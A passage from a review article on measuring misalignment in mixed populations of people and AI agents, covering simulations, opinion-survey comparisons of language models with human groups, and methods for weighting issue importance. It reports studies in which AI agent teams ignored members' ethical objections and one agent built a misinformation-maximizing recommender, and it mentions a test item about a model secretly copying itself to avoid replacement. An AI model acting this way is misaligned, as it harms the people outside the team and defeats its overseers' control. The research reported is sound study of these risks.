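In CIVA, the outcome also depends on the number of residents. Zhang and colleagues started communities with between 3 and 33 residents and estimated two population levels, a stable one and a lower one below which a community tends to die out. Without any change in values, the two levels were 19 residents apart. When half the residents rejected benevolence, the gap was only 5.4. Such a community would probably recover from losing three residents but not from losing eight. Its mix of goals and its misalignment score could be the same in both cases.

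Populations with less conflict can also survive less well. Zhang and colleagues had another model, GPT-5, count acts of cooperation and betrayal in the simulation records. Strengthening tradition increased cooperation relative to betrayal and made the distribution of resources more equal, but the population stayed smaller. In one case where residents rejected power, they opposed hierarchy so strongly that they had little incentive to expand, and the community kept declining. The traditional community would score well on an accurate measure of conflict, but that score would be a poor basis for predicting its population.

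### Tipping points from conformity

Researchers can predict some tipping points by measuring how agents respond to one another. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) gave each of 50 copies of a language model one of two opinions. They then repeatedly picked an agent at random, showed it the opinions of all the others, and asked which opinion it supported. They did this with nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, on topics from immigration policy to cats and dogs.

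For almost all models and opinions, the chance that an agent chose opinion A was close to

P = ½(1 + tanh[β(m + h)])

Here m is the share of agents who hold A minus the share who hold B, β is how strongly the agent follows the majority, and h is the agent's own bias toward A. Tanh is an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1.

Suppose β is 2 and the bias h is 0.2. An agent that sees an even split chooses A 69% of the time, but if nine in ten of the others hold B, it chooses A only 8% of the time. A large population that starts out mostly on B will stay there, with about 94% of agents holding B, even though each agent would lean toward A if the others were evenly split. With β at 2, a population can stay mostly on B in this way for any bias smaller than about 0.27. With a stronger bias, it moves back to A.

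For Google's Gemma 3 27B, more than 60% of opinion pairs fell within the range where such traps exist, compared with about 30% for OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. De Marzo and colleagues also added "stubborn" agents that never changed their opinion. On whether to classify people by gender self-identification or biological sex, 35 stubborn agents reversed the opinion of 50 Gemma agents, which kept the new opinion after the researchers removed the stubborn ones. On renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents had only a temporary effect. Across the models, the number of stubborn agents needed to tip a population was close to what the formula predicted.

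The population model has no variables for β or h. It also can't distinguish the two outcomes if the population consists only of these agents, because the area score is close to 0 whether nearly everyone holds A or nearly everyone holds B. Adding people who support one of the opinions would reveal the difference, as long as the analyst kept the human–AI part of the score separate.

De Marzo and colleagues call a group misaligned when it ends up with the opposite of the opinion it would reach if it started evenly split. The opinion reached from an even split may not be the one people want the group to hold. The agents had no memory and didn't exchange arguments, so groups that discuss an issue may behave differently.

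### The same mix in different games

Willis and colleagues varied the mix of goals more finely and used newer models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. They asked each model to describe a strategy for a game and then turn it into code. Half the strategies were "Collective", written to benefit the group, and half were "Selfish". The researchers combined strategies from the same model in groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256, and measured the total payoff over 20 rounds.

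In one game, players can contribute to a public good. The game doubles the contributions and divides them equally among all players. The group does best if everyone contributes, but in larger groups each player does better by not contributing. For Claude and GPT, the total payoff collapsed when about 40% of the strategies were Collective. Gemini avoided a collapse because its Selfish strategies cooperated more often.

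In the disaster game, the payoff was highest when between 40 and 50% of strategies were Collective. Above that range, the extra contributors gave up their unit without any benefit.

If the two attitudes count as opposite goals, the area score is highest for a group split evenly between them. In the disaster game, that group gets almost the best result, even though it has the most conflict by this measure. In the public goods game, a group with 20% Collective strategies has the same score as one with 80%, although the first group's payoff is much lower for Claude and GPT. An analyst could choose conflict values that fit either game, but only by already understanding the game well enough to predict the outcome.

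Which population does best also depends on the environment. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) compares populations of altruists, selfish agents and an even mix of the two, each living off a shared resource. In simulations with rule-based agents, altruists did best in a harsh environment and the mixed population in a rich one. Larger language models also did better as altruists. Smaller ones often survived longer when they were selfish, because the altruists sometimes harvested too little and starved.

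Willis and colleagues also simulated 512 users who could copy more successful users' choice of model and attitude. In the public goods game with groups of 64, only 11% of users still had Collective strategies at the end, and the payoff was 4% of the way from the worst possible result to the best. The area score for attitudes would have been about 0.20, well below the 0.50 of an even mix, because most users had ended up with the same selfish attitude. With groups of four, 40% of users kept Collective strategies and the payoff was 65% of the way to the best result.

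### How group size changes the outcome

Group size can change the result even when the agents are identical. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025), agents play a naming game in which two randomly drawn agents each choose one of two words. They gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five interactions, and nobody tells the agents to reach a population-wide consensus.

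The researchers used GPT-4o and three open models, Phi-4, QwQ-32B and Llama 3.1 70B, with eleven pairs of words. An agent that chooses between two words and remembers up to five interactions can be in only 1,365 states. They extracted each model's probability of choosing each word in every state, and used these probabilities to simulate populations too large to run directly.

In populations of 24 agents, with 1,000 runs for each combination, interaction sometimes strengthened individual agents' preferences, sometimes reversed them, and sometimes created a preference where there had been none. For "her" and "his", the four models had nearly identical individual tendencies, but Phi and QwQ populations favoured "her" while GPT-4o and Llama populations favoured "his".

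Larger populations made the outcome more certain. For GPT-4o agents choosing between "White" and "African", the share of runs that ended in agreement on "African" rose from 63% to 72%, 98% and 100% over four increasing population sizes. Above a certain size, which ranged from two agents to about 10,000 depending on the model and words, every population that reached a consensus settled on the same word. Llama agents on their own preferred "straight" to "gay", and this preference reversed only in groups of six or more.

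Kierans and colleagues also found that large populations were more predictable, but in their simulations the expected score was the same at every size. Here the likely outcome changes with population size, so a test with a handful of agents may wrongly predict the outcome for a thousand. Once a population agrees on a word, its area score is 0 regardless of the word.

Flint and colleagues used only populations in which every agent ran on the same model, and they chose word pairs known to be sensitive to bias. The results therefore show that population size can matter a great deal, but not how often it does in mixed populations or on ordinary tasks.

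### Teams that share a goal

Agents can agree with one another and still do something that others object to. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), from Anthropic and elsewhere, studied this in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*. They compared teams of AI agents, which had different roles and a common task, with a single agent running on the same model.

The researchers used ten consulting tasks and two software tasks in which profit and ethics conflict. The consulting tasks come from real cases in which US regulators took action against companies. In one, a regional bank wants to increase its market presence and profit margins. Countrywide Financial had pursued the same goals through discriminatory lending. One software task is to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, where treating a patient costs eight times as much as discharging one.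 A language model graded the consulting proposals for business value and for adherence to principles adapted from Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models. For the software, they measured results directly, such as the share of sepsis cases missed.

With Claude Opus 4.1, teams did better on business goals and worse on ethics than single agents. Part of the ethics gap arose because single agents refused more often, and refusals received a perfect ethics score. Excluding refusals reduced the gap in the consulting tasks from 2.92 to 2.27 points on a scale from 1 to 7. Human raters, who didn't know which proposals came from teams, gave team proposals an average of 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.72 for proposals from single agents.

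The records of the teams' work suggest why. Agents with narrow tasks, such as financial projections, did them without considering the ethics of the whole proposal. Some agents did raise concerns, but other agents ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. In a software team building a news recommender, one agent devised a strategy that maximized misinformation, and another approved it despite having a more balanced algorithm of its own.

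A pairwise score calculated within such a team would miss most of this. If the only issue area is completing the client's proposal, all the agents share a goal and the score is 0. The people whom the bank discriminates against are outside the team, so their conflict with the team counts only if the analyst includes them in the population. When a team ignores one member's objections, the score still counts that member's conflicts in full, although they no longer affect the result.

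The gap varies by model and task. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the difference in ethics scores shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 in consulting and from 0.15 to 0.01 in the sepsis task. In the other software task, recommending news articles, the difference stayed at 0.14. Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap for OpenAI's models. GPT-4.1 had low ethics scores both alone and in teams, and GPT-5 mini had trouble following the instructions for working in a team.

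The researchers also built 90 consulting teams of 3 to 16 agents and varied the share of agents whose prompts encouraged them to ignore ethics. A larger share of benign agents raised the ethics score and lowered the business score. The most efficient teams, which no other team beat on one score without doing worse on the other, often consisted entirely of benign agents or entirely of agents encouraged to ignore ethics. A pairwise score would be 0 for both kinds of team, even the one encouraged to ignore ethics.

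## Surveys that compare people and language models question by question

Researchers choose each agent's goals in a simulation, but they have to find out the goals of real people and AI systems, and the simplest way is to ask. Pollsters have long asked thousands of people the same questions, and since 2023 researchers have also asked language models those questions.

### Testing contention on real disputes

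The first tests of contention on real data involved only people. Dori-Hacohen and colleagues used polls in which the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, asked 2,002 American adults and about 3,700 American scientists about the same 13 topics. Contention over offshore drilling, fracking and biofuel was similar in the two groups. Contention over evolution, climate change and animal research was high among the public and low among scientists. The gap was widest for evolution, where 98% of the scientists said that living things have evolved over time, while 31% of the public said that living things have always existed in their present form. If everyone else in each group took the opposite view, contention was 0.08 among scientists and 0.86 among the public.

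This matches the common remark that evolution is politically but not scientifically controversial. The match is a weak test, because the researchers calculated contention from percentages that anyone could read in the poll.

In the votes the researchers analysed, contention depended heavily on who was counted in the population. In Gibraltar, where 95.9% voted to remain in the European Union, contention was far below the national figure. For the 2016 US presidential election, contention was 0.89 among voters but 0.31 when the researchers included the estimated 41.1% of eligible voters who did not vote. Contention also depended on which options were included. Utah's was nearly the lowest of any state when only Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton were compared, but the highest when the other candidates were included, because 21.3% of Utah's voters chose Evan McMullin.

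The presidential election had almost the same contention score as the poll about the colours of the dress, so Jang and colleagues added a measure of importance to tell such cases apart. They took some of their evidence from iSideWith, a website where people give their positions on political issues and rate how important each issue is. Incentives for trucks to run on alternative fuels were contentious but unimportant, while federal protection of national parks was somewhat important but had a contention score of only 0.26.

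These examples show that contention and importance can differ, but they don't show that multiplying the two gives a better measure of controversy. Jang and colleagues tested whether it does on Wikipedia. They estimated how often pairs of editors were in conflict over an article, and measured its importance by the share of all editors who had changed it. They then checked how well several scores ranked articles, using 1,551 articles that other people had already judged controversial.

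They evaluated the scores by AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen controversial article above a randomly chosen uncontroversial one. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and a random one has 0.5.

| Score | Alone | Multiplied by importance |
|---|---|---|
| Contention | 0.649 | 0.660 |
| M, an older score for controversy on Wikipedia | 0.649 | 0.630 |

Multiplying contention by importance put 11 more pairs in every 1,000 in the right order, but multiplying the older score by importance put 19 more in the wrong order. Jang and colleagues give no margin of error, so this is weak support for multiplying. The number of editors may also be a poor measure of importance, since a popular singer's article can attract many editors who disagree about very little.

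### Comparing a model with a population

In 2023, Santurkar and colleagues put opinion poll questions to language models. Their dataset, OpinionQA, has 1,506 multiple-choice questions from 15 rounds of a Pew survey. That year, Durmus and colleagues also released GlobalOpinionQA, which combines questions from Pew and the World Values Survey and covers many countries.

*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) sets out the usual calculation. For each question, the researcher finds the model's distribution of answers, from the probability it gives to each option. The next step is to measure the distance between this distribution and that of a group of people. The average distance over all N questions then gives a score:

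representativeness = 1 − (sum of the distances) ÷ N

The distance between people's answers and a model's is usually the Wasserstein distance, the least movement that turns one distribution into the other. Movement is the share of answers that move multiplied by the number of steps they move, and here the result is divided by the length of the scale. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this distance because it accounts for the order of the answers. Moving an answer from "strongly agree" to "agree" adds less to the distance than moving it to "strongly disagree".

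Suppose 60% of a group support assisted dying, 20% are neutral and 20% oppose it. Model A's answers are 40% support, 20% neutral and 40% opposition. To match the group, 20% of its answers have to move two steps on a scale two steps long, so the distance is 0.20. Model B never supports assisted dying and opposes it 80% of the time. In its case 60% of the answers have to move two steps, and the distance is 0.60. With three more questions, the results might be:

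| Question | Distance for model A | Distance for model B |
|---|---|---|
| Assisted dying | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Income tax | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Immigration | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear power | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Average | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Both models have a representativeness of 0.80, although B is much further from the group on assisted dying. The average also weights every question equally, so it would be 0.80 however much the group cared about assisted dying.

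Distance between distributions differs from conflict between agents. If a group splits evenly on a yes-or-no question, a model that says "yes" half the time has a distance of 0, and one that always says "yes" has a distance of 0.5. Yet a randomly chosen person will disagree with either model half the time, so the human–AI part of the area score is 0.5 for both. A model scores higher on representativeness when it reproduces the group's disagreement. The two measures coincide only when the model always gives the same answer, because the distance is then the average gap between that answer and each person's answer.

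### Findings by group and by topic

*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) summarises the early results. Santurkar and colleagues found that models represented people unevenly by education, religion and social class, while Durmus and colleagues found that models were closer to Western opinion. Both found that people's answers varied more than the models' did. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) points out that two OpenAI models that usually sounded liberal in OpinionQA gave notably conservative answers about religion.

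More recent models are still closer to some groups than to others. On OpinionQA, GPT-4.1 has a representativeness of 0.709 for Democrats and 0.662 for Republicans, according to *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*. Further training can change a model's answers on topics the training didn't cover. Versions trained on left-leaning material about either economics or music shifted substantially on gun policy, family and relationships, sexual harassment and economic inequality.

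The most detailed study of current models is European. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, compared ten models with 50,116 people in 30 countries who took part in the European Social Survey in 2023 and 2024. They put 47 questions about values and opinions to each model 20 times, in English, and used its most common answer. For each person and question, they calculated

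agreement = 1 − |person's answer − model's answer| ÷ number of possible answers

and averaged the result over questions. As published, the formula divides by the number of answers instead of the number of steps between them, so opposite ends of a five-point scale score 0.2 instead of 0.

| Comparison | Difference in average agreement |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, all respondents | 0.164 |
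| Swedes and Bulgarians, all models | 0.090 |
| Protestants and Muslims, all models | 0.051 |
| People most and least comfortable on their household income, all models | 0.039 |
| Women and men, all models | 0.010 |

Models agreed more with people who were richer, better educated, less religious and more interested in politics. The differences are small, but each is an average over dozens of questions, so the gap on a single question could be much larger. Wightman and colleagues also checked whether countries differ only because their populations differ in age, education, income and so on. When they reweighted the respondents to remove those differences, the gaps between countries hardly changed.

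Which model people use makes more difference than which group they belong to. Some of Claude Opus 4.7's lead may come from its tendency to choose the middle of the scale, though, since a middle answer is never more than half the scale away from anyone's, even if few people hold that view. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found a similar tendency in older models, whose profiles of all countries' cultures sat close together near the middle of nearly every dimension, unlike the survey data. Wightman and colleagues concluded that the extremeness of people's answers doesn't explain their main findings but may account for part of the pattern, especially for Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large.

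Twenty-one of the 47 questions measure abstract personal values by describing a fictional person and asking how similar the respondent is to that person. For most models, a respondent's country explained much less of the variation in agreement on these questions than on the full set. Wightman and colleagues warn that people with identical abstract values may hold opposite opinions on practical matters. A survey of values alone could therefore miss a conflict over policy.

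Refusals can also hide conflict. The researchers left out eight questions that at least one model wouldn't answer, most of them about controversial topics or particular institutions. Nine of the ten models scored slightly lower on the remaining questions than on all the questions they had answered, so in this case the omission didn't make the models look better.

Current models are fairly good at estimating what other people think, which is a different task from giving an opinion. In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026), Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 estimated how groups had answered European surveys. They got the direction of 79 to 83% of group differences right, counting an estimate of no difference as half right. A statistical model based on demographics got 77% right.

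Language models' accuracy varies widely by place and topic. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) compares four models' placements of countries on a map of cultural values with the latest World Values Survey. The average error ranges from 0.09 for Iran to 0.40 for Thailand. In *A Cross-Cultural Comparison of LLM-based Public Opinion Simulation* (2025), the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 simulated American opinion on abortion well but Chinese opinion on capitalism poorly. Most of the error was in simulating people with low incomes or no college degree. An average over both topics would not show which people the model misrepresents.

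### Well-known and obscure issues

A survey comparison is most informative when a model has a settled position on each issue. In *VAL-Bench*, Gupta, O'Shea and Barez (2025) tested for this by asking models to argue both sides of an issue. A model with a stable view will resist one of the two requests. They built 114,745 pairs of prompts from Wikipedia's sections on controversies. For example, they asked models in one prompt to explain why they believe sweatshops are bad for workers overall, and in the paired prompt to explain why they believe sweatshops are a necessary part of economic development.

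Another language model rated how much the two answers agreed, and the researchers converted the average rating to a consistency score from 0 to 100. Refusing both requests scores 100, and refusing only one scores 50. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 68, the chat version of GPT-5 scored 19, and a model without any alignment training scored 7, though all three models are now old.

Gupta and colleagues attribute much of the variation to refusals, but by their figures, refusals played a smaller role. Claude Haiku 3.5, which had the highest score, refused at least one request in 46% of pairs. Leaving out those pairs would raise its score only from 69 to about 71. Claude Sonnet 4 would rise from 68 to about 69. Another kind of evasion may have helped it more, since in 24% of its answers it said it had too little information, and two such answers can count as consistent.

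Models were more consistent on issues that the public knows well, and they also refused to answer more often. Gupta and colleagues had a language model rate public awareness of each issue from 1 to 5. Damage that the television programme *Top Gear* did to a parish got a 2, for example, and the legal rights of fetuses got a 5. Refusals don't explain the greater consistency, because it also appeared in GPT-5's chat version and DeepSeek-R1, which hardly ever refuse. The researchers suggest that alignment training data concentrates on prominent issues. There is little evidence at the ends of the scale, as only about 0.1% of issues were rated 1 and 0.8% were rated 5.

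For a misalignment score, this means that a model's goal on an obscure issue may depend on who is asking. In a dispute over a new car park, the developer and the neighbours might each phrase the question their own way and find that the model agrees with them. A neutral survey question would record only one position. Consistency also doesn't show whether a position is good. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that a model can score highly on consistency with values that many people consider undesirable.

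### Asking users for one judgement

Researchers can also ask users how well a system reflects their values, without asking about individual issues. Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction*, developed a 13-item questionnaire to do this. They started with 1,429 items from earlier questionnaires and reduced them to 106 with the help of experts. Then 607 users in the United States and Britain each rated one of six scenarios, involving systems such as a self-driving car, a household robot or a chatbot that plans trips. The researchers removed careless responses and analysed the remaining 518.

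The ratings separated into two parts. "Value understanding" covers whether the system seems to grasp what matters to the user, for example whether it "can put itself in my shoes". "Value manifestation" covers whether its actions reflect what the user wants. Users answer each item on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers reverse the scores on negatively worded items, average the items in each part, and then average the two parts.

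The researchers checked the scale by comparing pairs of scenarios. In one pair, a self-driving car turned across traffic either carefully or riskily. In another, a travel agent planned a budget trip either to London in England or, by mistake, to expensive places in London, Ontario. Scores for value manifestation differed by 0.81 standard deviations for the car and 0.96 for the travel agent. Scores for value understanding differed less, by 0.24 standard deviations for the car and 0.45 for the travel agent.

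So the scale shows when a system serves its user badly, but not necessarily why. An agent that confused two cities, which is mainly a mistake, could get the same low score as one that knew the right city but earned a commission on hotels in the other. Value manifestation also had a correlation of 0.67 with how reliable and competent users thought the system was.

An overall judgement, unlike an average of area scores, lets users give each issue as much weight as they think it deserves. But it doesn't show which issue is the problem. The shopper who likes the recommender's grocery suggestions and regrets its clearance offers might give it a 3, and so might someone who finds it mediocre at everything. Hegemann and colleagues recommend reporting the two parts separately, which helps distinguish a system that misunderstands its user from one that understands but acts badly. A researcher could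 give the questionnaire once for each issue area to locate a conflict, though nobody has validated it for that use. Hegemann and colleagues also warn that a system trained to raise its score might learn only to appear understanding.

### When the wording changes the answer

Khan and colleagues give reasons to doubt survey scores for models. They put 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and changed only the format. They reversed the order of the options or asked for the number of an answer instead of its text. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often shifted a model's answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries in the human data. A change of format could therefore make the same model look closer to a different country.

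Including a neutral option can matter even more. An earlier study forced GPT-4o to choose between saving lives in different countries, and concluded that it valued some nationalities above others. Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison on a five-point scale with "no preference" in the middle, and GPT-4o chose the middle every time. When they removed that option, the preferences came back. In the population model, GPT-4o would have no goal, and so no conflict with anyone, when the neutral option was included, but it would have conflicts when the option was removed. The forced choice may still be the right one to study, because a hospital system with one free bed has to assign it to someone.

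They also tested whether a few issues can represent many. They grouped 65 countries by six cultural dimensions, then tried to recover the groups from fewer dimensions. With only one or two, the result was close to random guessing, both for the models' answers and for human data. This counts against making broad claims from short questionnaires and supports measuring each issue separately.

Khan and colleagues allow that models may be stable in particular circumstances, and they don't conclude that such evaluations are fundamentally invalid. They recommend that researchers register their methods in advance so that they can't pick the format with the most striking result. Newer models also vary a lot in stability. In the European study, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same answer all 20 times on 77% of the questions, but DeepSeek V4 did so on only 15%. Taking the most common answer deals with this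 randomness but not with the effects of wording or order, because Wightman and colleagues used one format throughout. It would be safer to try several formats and report only the group differences that appear in all of them.

### Answers and actions

Even a stable answer may be a poor guide to what a system does. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that a model answering a questionnaire and an agent built on the same model are in very different situations. In a questionnaire, the model might read that the company will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, and then answer whether it would. An agent would have to piece together the same facts from emails, chat messages and files, and nobody would list the options for it. It would also act over many steps, adjusting to the results, with software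 that gives it tools, memory and help with planning.

In some experiments, models refused harmful requests in a chat but often carried them out as agents. In another, standard alignment training made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not in agent tasks. This evidence is preliminary, and nobody yet knows how much models' behavior generally differs between the two settings.

Other studies disagree about how far a model's descriptions of itself predict its behaviour. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) tested questions about traits on which language models actually differ, in case earlier questionnaires had failed because they were designed for people. The answers still didn't predict behaviour, except how wordy a model was. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) finds that self-reports predict behaviour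 under some conditions and not others. The conditions it examines include how specific the questions are and whether the model answers them in the same session in which it acts.

The objection matters less for some uses. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young exempt questionnaires that are not used to infer behaviour in deployment, such as tests of whether a model can predict people's moral judgments. Opinion surveys are also reasonable evidence of what a chatbot will tell someone who asks for its view on immigration, provided the answer stays the same when the question is reworded. They are much weaker evidence of what an agent will do with access to someone's email and bank account. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) partly addresses this weakness by comparing models' choices in everyday dilemmas with 23,000 human judgments. The dilemmas are more concrete than survey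 questions, but they are still written descriptions.

### Whose opinions count

A comparison also needs a defined population. In *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, Dönmez and Falenska (2026) reviewed 281 papers, published from 2022 to 2025, on aligning language models with social expectations. They report, without giving a count, that researchers frequently fail to define whose values or preferences they mean. When they labelled what each paper was trying to align, the most common label was "underspecified". They assigned these labels from titles and abstracts, so some papers may give more detail in the full text.

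Dönmez and Falenska recommend that researchers state whose judgments they represent, how they handle disagreement, and how far their conclusions extend. Opinion surveys are clearer than most methods about whose judgments they represent, because pollsters have to decide whom to sample. The European Social Survey, for example, covers people aged 15 and over who live in private households in participating countries.

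But a well-defined sample can still produce an average for the wrong population. Wightman and colleagues chose not to weight countries by population, so that large ones wouldn't dominate the results. That is sensible for comparing Sweden with Bulgaria, but it gives people in small countries more than their share of influence on the overall agreement of 0.745 for Claude Opus 4.7. The figure therefore doesn't estimate agreement with Europeans as a whole, or with the people who use Claude, who may be younger, richer or better educated than the survey's respondents.

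## Where the conflict values and importance weights come from

A survey can show where people stand on an issue, but the population model also requires a conflict value for every pair of goals and an importance weight for every agent in every area. Kierans and colleagues chose most of these using their own judgment in their case studies. Psychologists, political scientists and AI researchers have measured quantities similar to both, usually for other purposes.

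### Conflict between two positions

The simplest way to get a conflict value is to put two positions on a scale and measure the distance between them. In *Disagreement Judgments Capture More than Differences in Beliefs*, Oktar, Byers and Lombrozo tested whether people judge disagreement this way. They asked 238 American adults to rate three statements about science, religion, politics or morality from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). Each participant then saw how twelve fictional people had rated the same statements, and said how much they disagreed with each fictional person.

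The researchers compared several statistical models by how well they predicted ratings left out of the fitting. A score closer to 0 is better.

| What the model uses | Score relative to the best model |
|---|---|
| Distance, side of the midpoint, extremity and direction | 0 |
| Distance, side and extremity | −13.8 (± 10.8) |
| Distance and side | −160.8 (± 37.6) |
| Distance, side and direction | −165.2 (± 37.5) |
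| Side only | −755.6 (± 85.5) |

"Extremity" is how far the participant's own belief is from the midpoint. "Direction" is whether the other person is on the participant's side and at least as extreme. Distance matters a great deal, and a simple count of agreements and disagreements loses most of the information. Extremity also matters, and direction adds a little once extremity is in the model.

This is awkward for the population model, which has one conflict value per pair. Suppose Alice rates a statement at 90 and Bob rates it at 60. They are 30 points apart, but only Alice's view is extreme, and to Bob she is further out on his own side. The best model can predict different conflict ratings from Alice and Bob.

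Multiplying conflict values by importance weights may also count strength of feeling twice. If people with strong views report more disagreement over the same gap, the conflict value already includes how strongly they feel. Ratings from people with no stake in the issue would reduce this problem.

A bigger limitation is that participants judged beliefs, while the model needs conflicts between goals. Two neighbours can disagree completely about whether God exists without wanting incompatible things. Asking raters how often both parties could get what they want would be closer to the model's definition. Perceived disagreement is more useful for predicting hostility. In the same experiment, extremity also improved predictions of how cold, incompetent or biased participants expected the other person to seem.

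### Asking people how much they care

Surveys often ask people how important an issue is to them personally. If the answers work as weights, a candidate's position should affect a person's vote more on the issues that person calls important. In *More Important, but for What Exactly?*, Leeper and Robison ran 48 tests of this effect, on issues from abortion to health insurance, using surveys of American presidential elections from 1980 to 2008.

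Only eight of the 48 tests showed a positive and statistically significant effect, and twelve showed an effect in the opposite direction. Chance alone would have produced two or three significant results. On average, the effect of a candidate's position was about five percentage points larger among people who rated the issue above the median in importance than among those who rated it below.

In real elections, voters may adopt their party's position or assume that a candidate they like agrees with them. Leeper and Robison therefore ran an experiment in which 743 people each chose between five pairs of fictional presidential candidates with random positions on five issues. The participants had rated the importance of the issues a week earlier.

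On immigration, carbon trading and a Pacific trade agreement, stated importance made almost no difference. On taxing the rich, being closer to the voter's position raised a candidate's chances by 9 percentage points among people who cared least and by 25 points among those who cared most. On sending ground troops against the Islamic State, the effect fell from 28 points to 5 as importance rose. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't rule out a moderate effect on some issues. But it is evidence against treating a survey rating of 0.9 as a measure of how much an issue influences someone's choices.

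*A Choice-Based Measure of Issue Importance in the Electorate* (Hanretty, Lauderdale and Vivyan, 2019) suggests why people's own ratings of issue importance perform poorly. People are reluctant to call a prominent issue unimportant. They also have little insight into how they make decisions, so they may rate an issue by how much news coverage it has had.

Still, research cited in *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cuetaking* found that people's attitudes were more stable on issues they called important, and harder for others to change. *Still not important enough*, a study of the 2020 presidential election, notes that voters seek out information on such issues, but describes the evidence on voting as "mixed at best". Importance ratings may therefore work quite well in a misalignment score meant to predict whose minds will change.

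### Inferring weights from choices

Hanretty and colleagues inferred importance from people's choices instead of asking about it directly. In January 2018 they surveyed 6,070 British adults about a pool of 34 issues, each with five ordered policy options. Each person gave a position on seven issues, then chose three times between two fictional candidates who had random positions on three of those seven. A voter who repeatedly rejects the candidate they disagree with on nuclear weapons shows that the issue matters to them, whether or not they would have said so.

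The researchers assumed that a candidate loses support in proportion to the gap between the candidate's position and the voter's, added up over the three issues. They then estimated how far apart the five options on each issue must be to explain the choices. If ψⱼ is the location of option j and πⱼ is the share of people who prefer it, then

importance = sum of πⱼ πₖ |ψⱼ − ψₖ| over all j and k

This is Rao's formula with the estimated gaps as the differences, so Hanretty and colleagues came close to calculating an area score for a real population. Each gap combines how different two policies are with how much people care about the difference. We can't use the choices to estimate each one separately, but the area score depends only on their product.

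The death penalty scored 0.85 and Britain's relationship with the European Union 0.84, the highest of the 34 issues. International trade scored lowest, at 0.30. Britain abolished the death penalty for murder in 1969, and the main parties hardly mentioned it in the 2017 election. When the same people were asked earlier to name the most important issue facing the country, 31% said Europe and 13% said terrorism, after three attacks in four months. Having people choose between candidates revealed a possible conflict over the death penalty that asking for the most important issue did not.

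The result for the National Health Service shows why an analyst should also look at the gaps between options. Private involvement in the service scored 0.41, which put it 23rd. Voters punished candidates heavily for positions far from their own, but almost 80% of voters preferred the two most public options and fewer than 5% the two most private. The low score is accurate for conflict among the British public. But an AI adviser that favoured privatisation would be in serious conflict with most of the population, which an analyst could predict from the gaps but not from the overall score.

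Three choices are too few to estimate one person's weights, so the researchers estimated how weights vary between groups. By their figures, a 30-year-old puts about 37% more weight on the relationship with the European Union than a 60-year-old with the same sex, education and interest in politics. The 60-year-old puts about 77% more weight on food production subsidies than the 30-year-old. An analyst could give each agent its group's typical weights, but these would be wrong for a pensioner who cares strongly about the relationship with the EU.

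Fictional candidates with only three known positions may also make people weigh issues they would ignore in a real election. The estimates come from voting, so they may not apply to what people want from a shopping app.

### Giving people a budget

Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten (2024), in *Who cares?*, compared three ways of measuring opinions on ten policy issues. They randomly assigned each person in a representative sample of American citizens to one method. One group said whether they favoured or opposed each policy, and how strongly. Another answered the same questions and also rated each issue's personal importance. The third used quadratic voting, in which each person gets 100 credits to buy votes for or against the policies. One vote on an issue costs one credit, two cost four and three cost nine.

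The rising price encourages people to spread their votes across issues. If every vote cost the same, someone who wanted the most influence on what they care about would spend all 100 credits on their top issue. With quadratic prices, they do best by buying votes on each issue in proportion to how much they care about it. Someone who cares about only two issues, one twice as much as the other, would buy about nine votes on the first and four on the second.

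Participants then had a chance to act on their opinions, for example by donating to a gun-control group or writing to a senator about the minimum wage. The plain questions predicted this behaviour reasonably well. Adding personal importance improved the predictions somewhat, and quadratic voting gave the most consistent improvement. One reason seems to be that quadratic voting separates people who care intensely from people who are repeating their party's position, when both would choose "strongly favour" on an ordinary scale. A limited budget makes it hard to vote strongly on every issue.

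Stated importance helped to predict donations and letters, but it barely helped to predict votes in the studies by Leeper and Robison. This is probably because a donation concerns one issue, whereas a vote for a president combines dozens of issues with party loyalty. In Leeper and Robison's experiment, sharing a voter's party raised a candidate's chances by about 22 percentage points.

Quadratic voting requires more concentration than a rating scale, and Cavaillé and colleagues warn that people who run short of credits may cut votes at random. The main weakness of quadratic voting as a source of weights is that it only compares issues within one person's list. Someone who cares intensely about all ten issues would buy about three votes on each, and so would someone who cares slightly about all of them.

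### Comparing one party's 0.9 with another's

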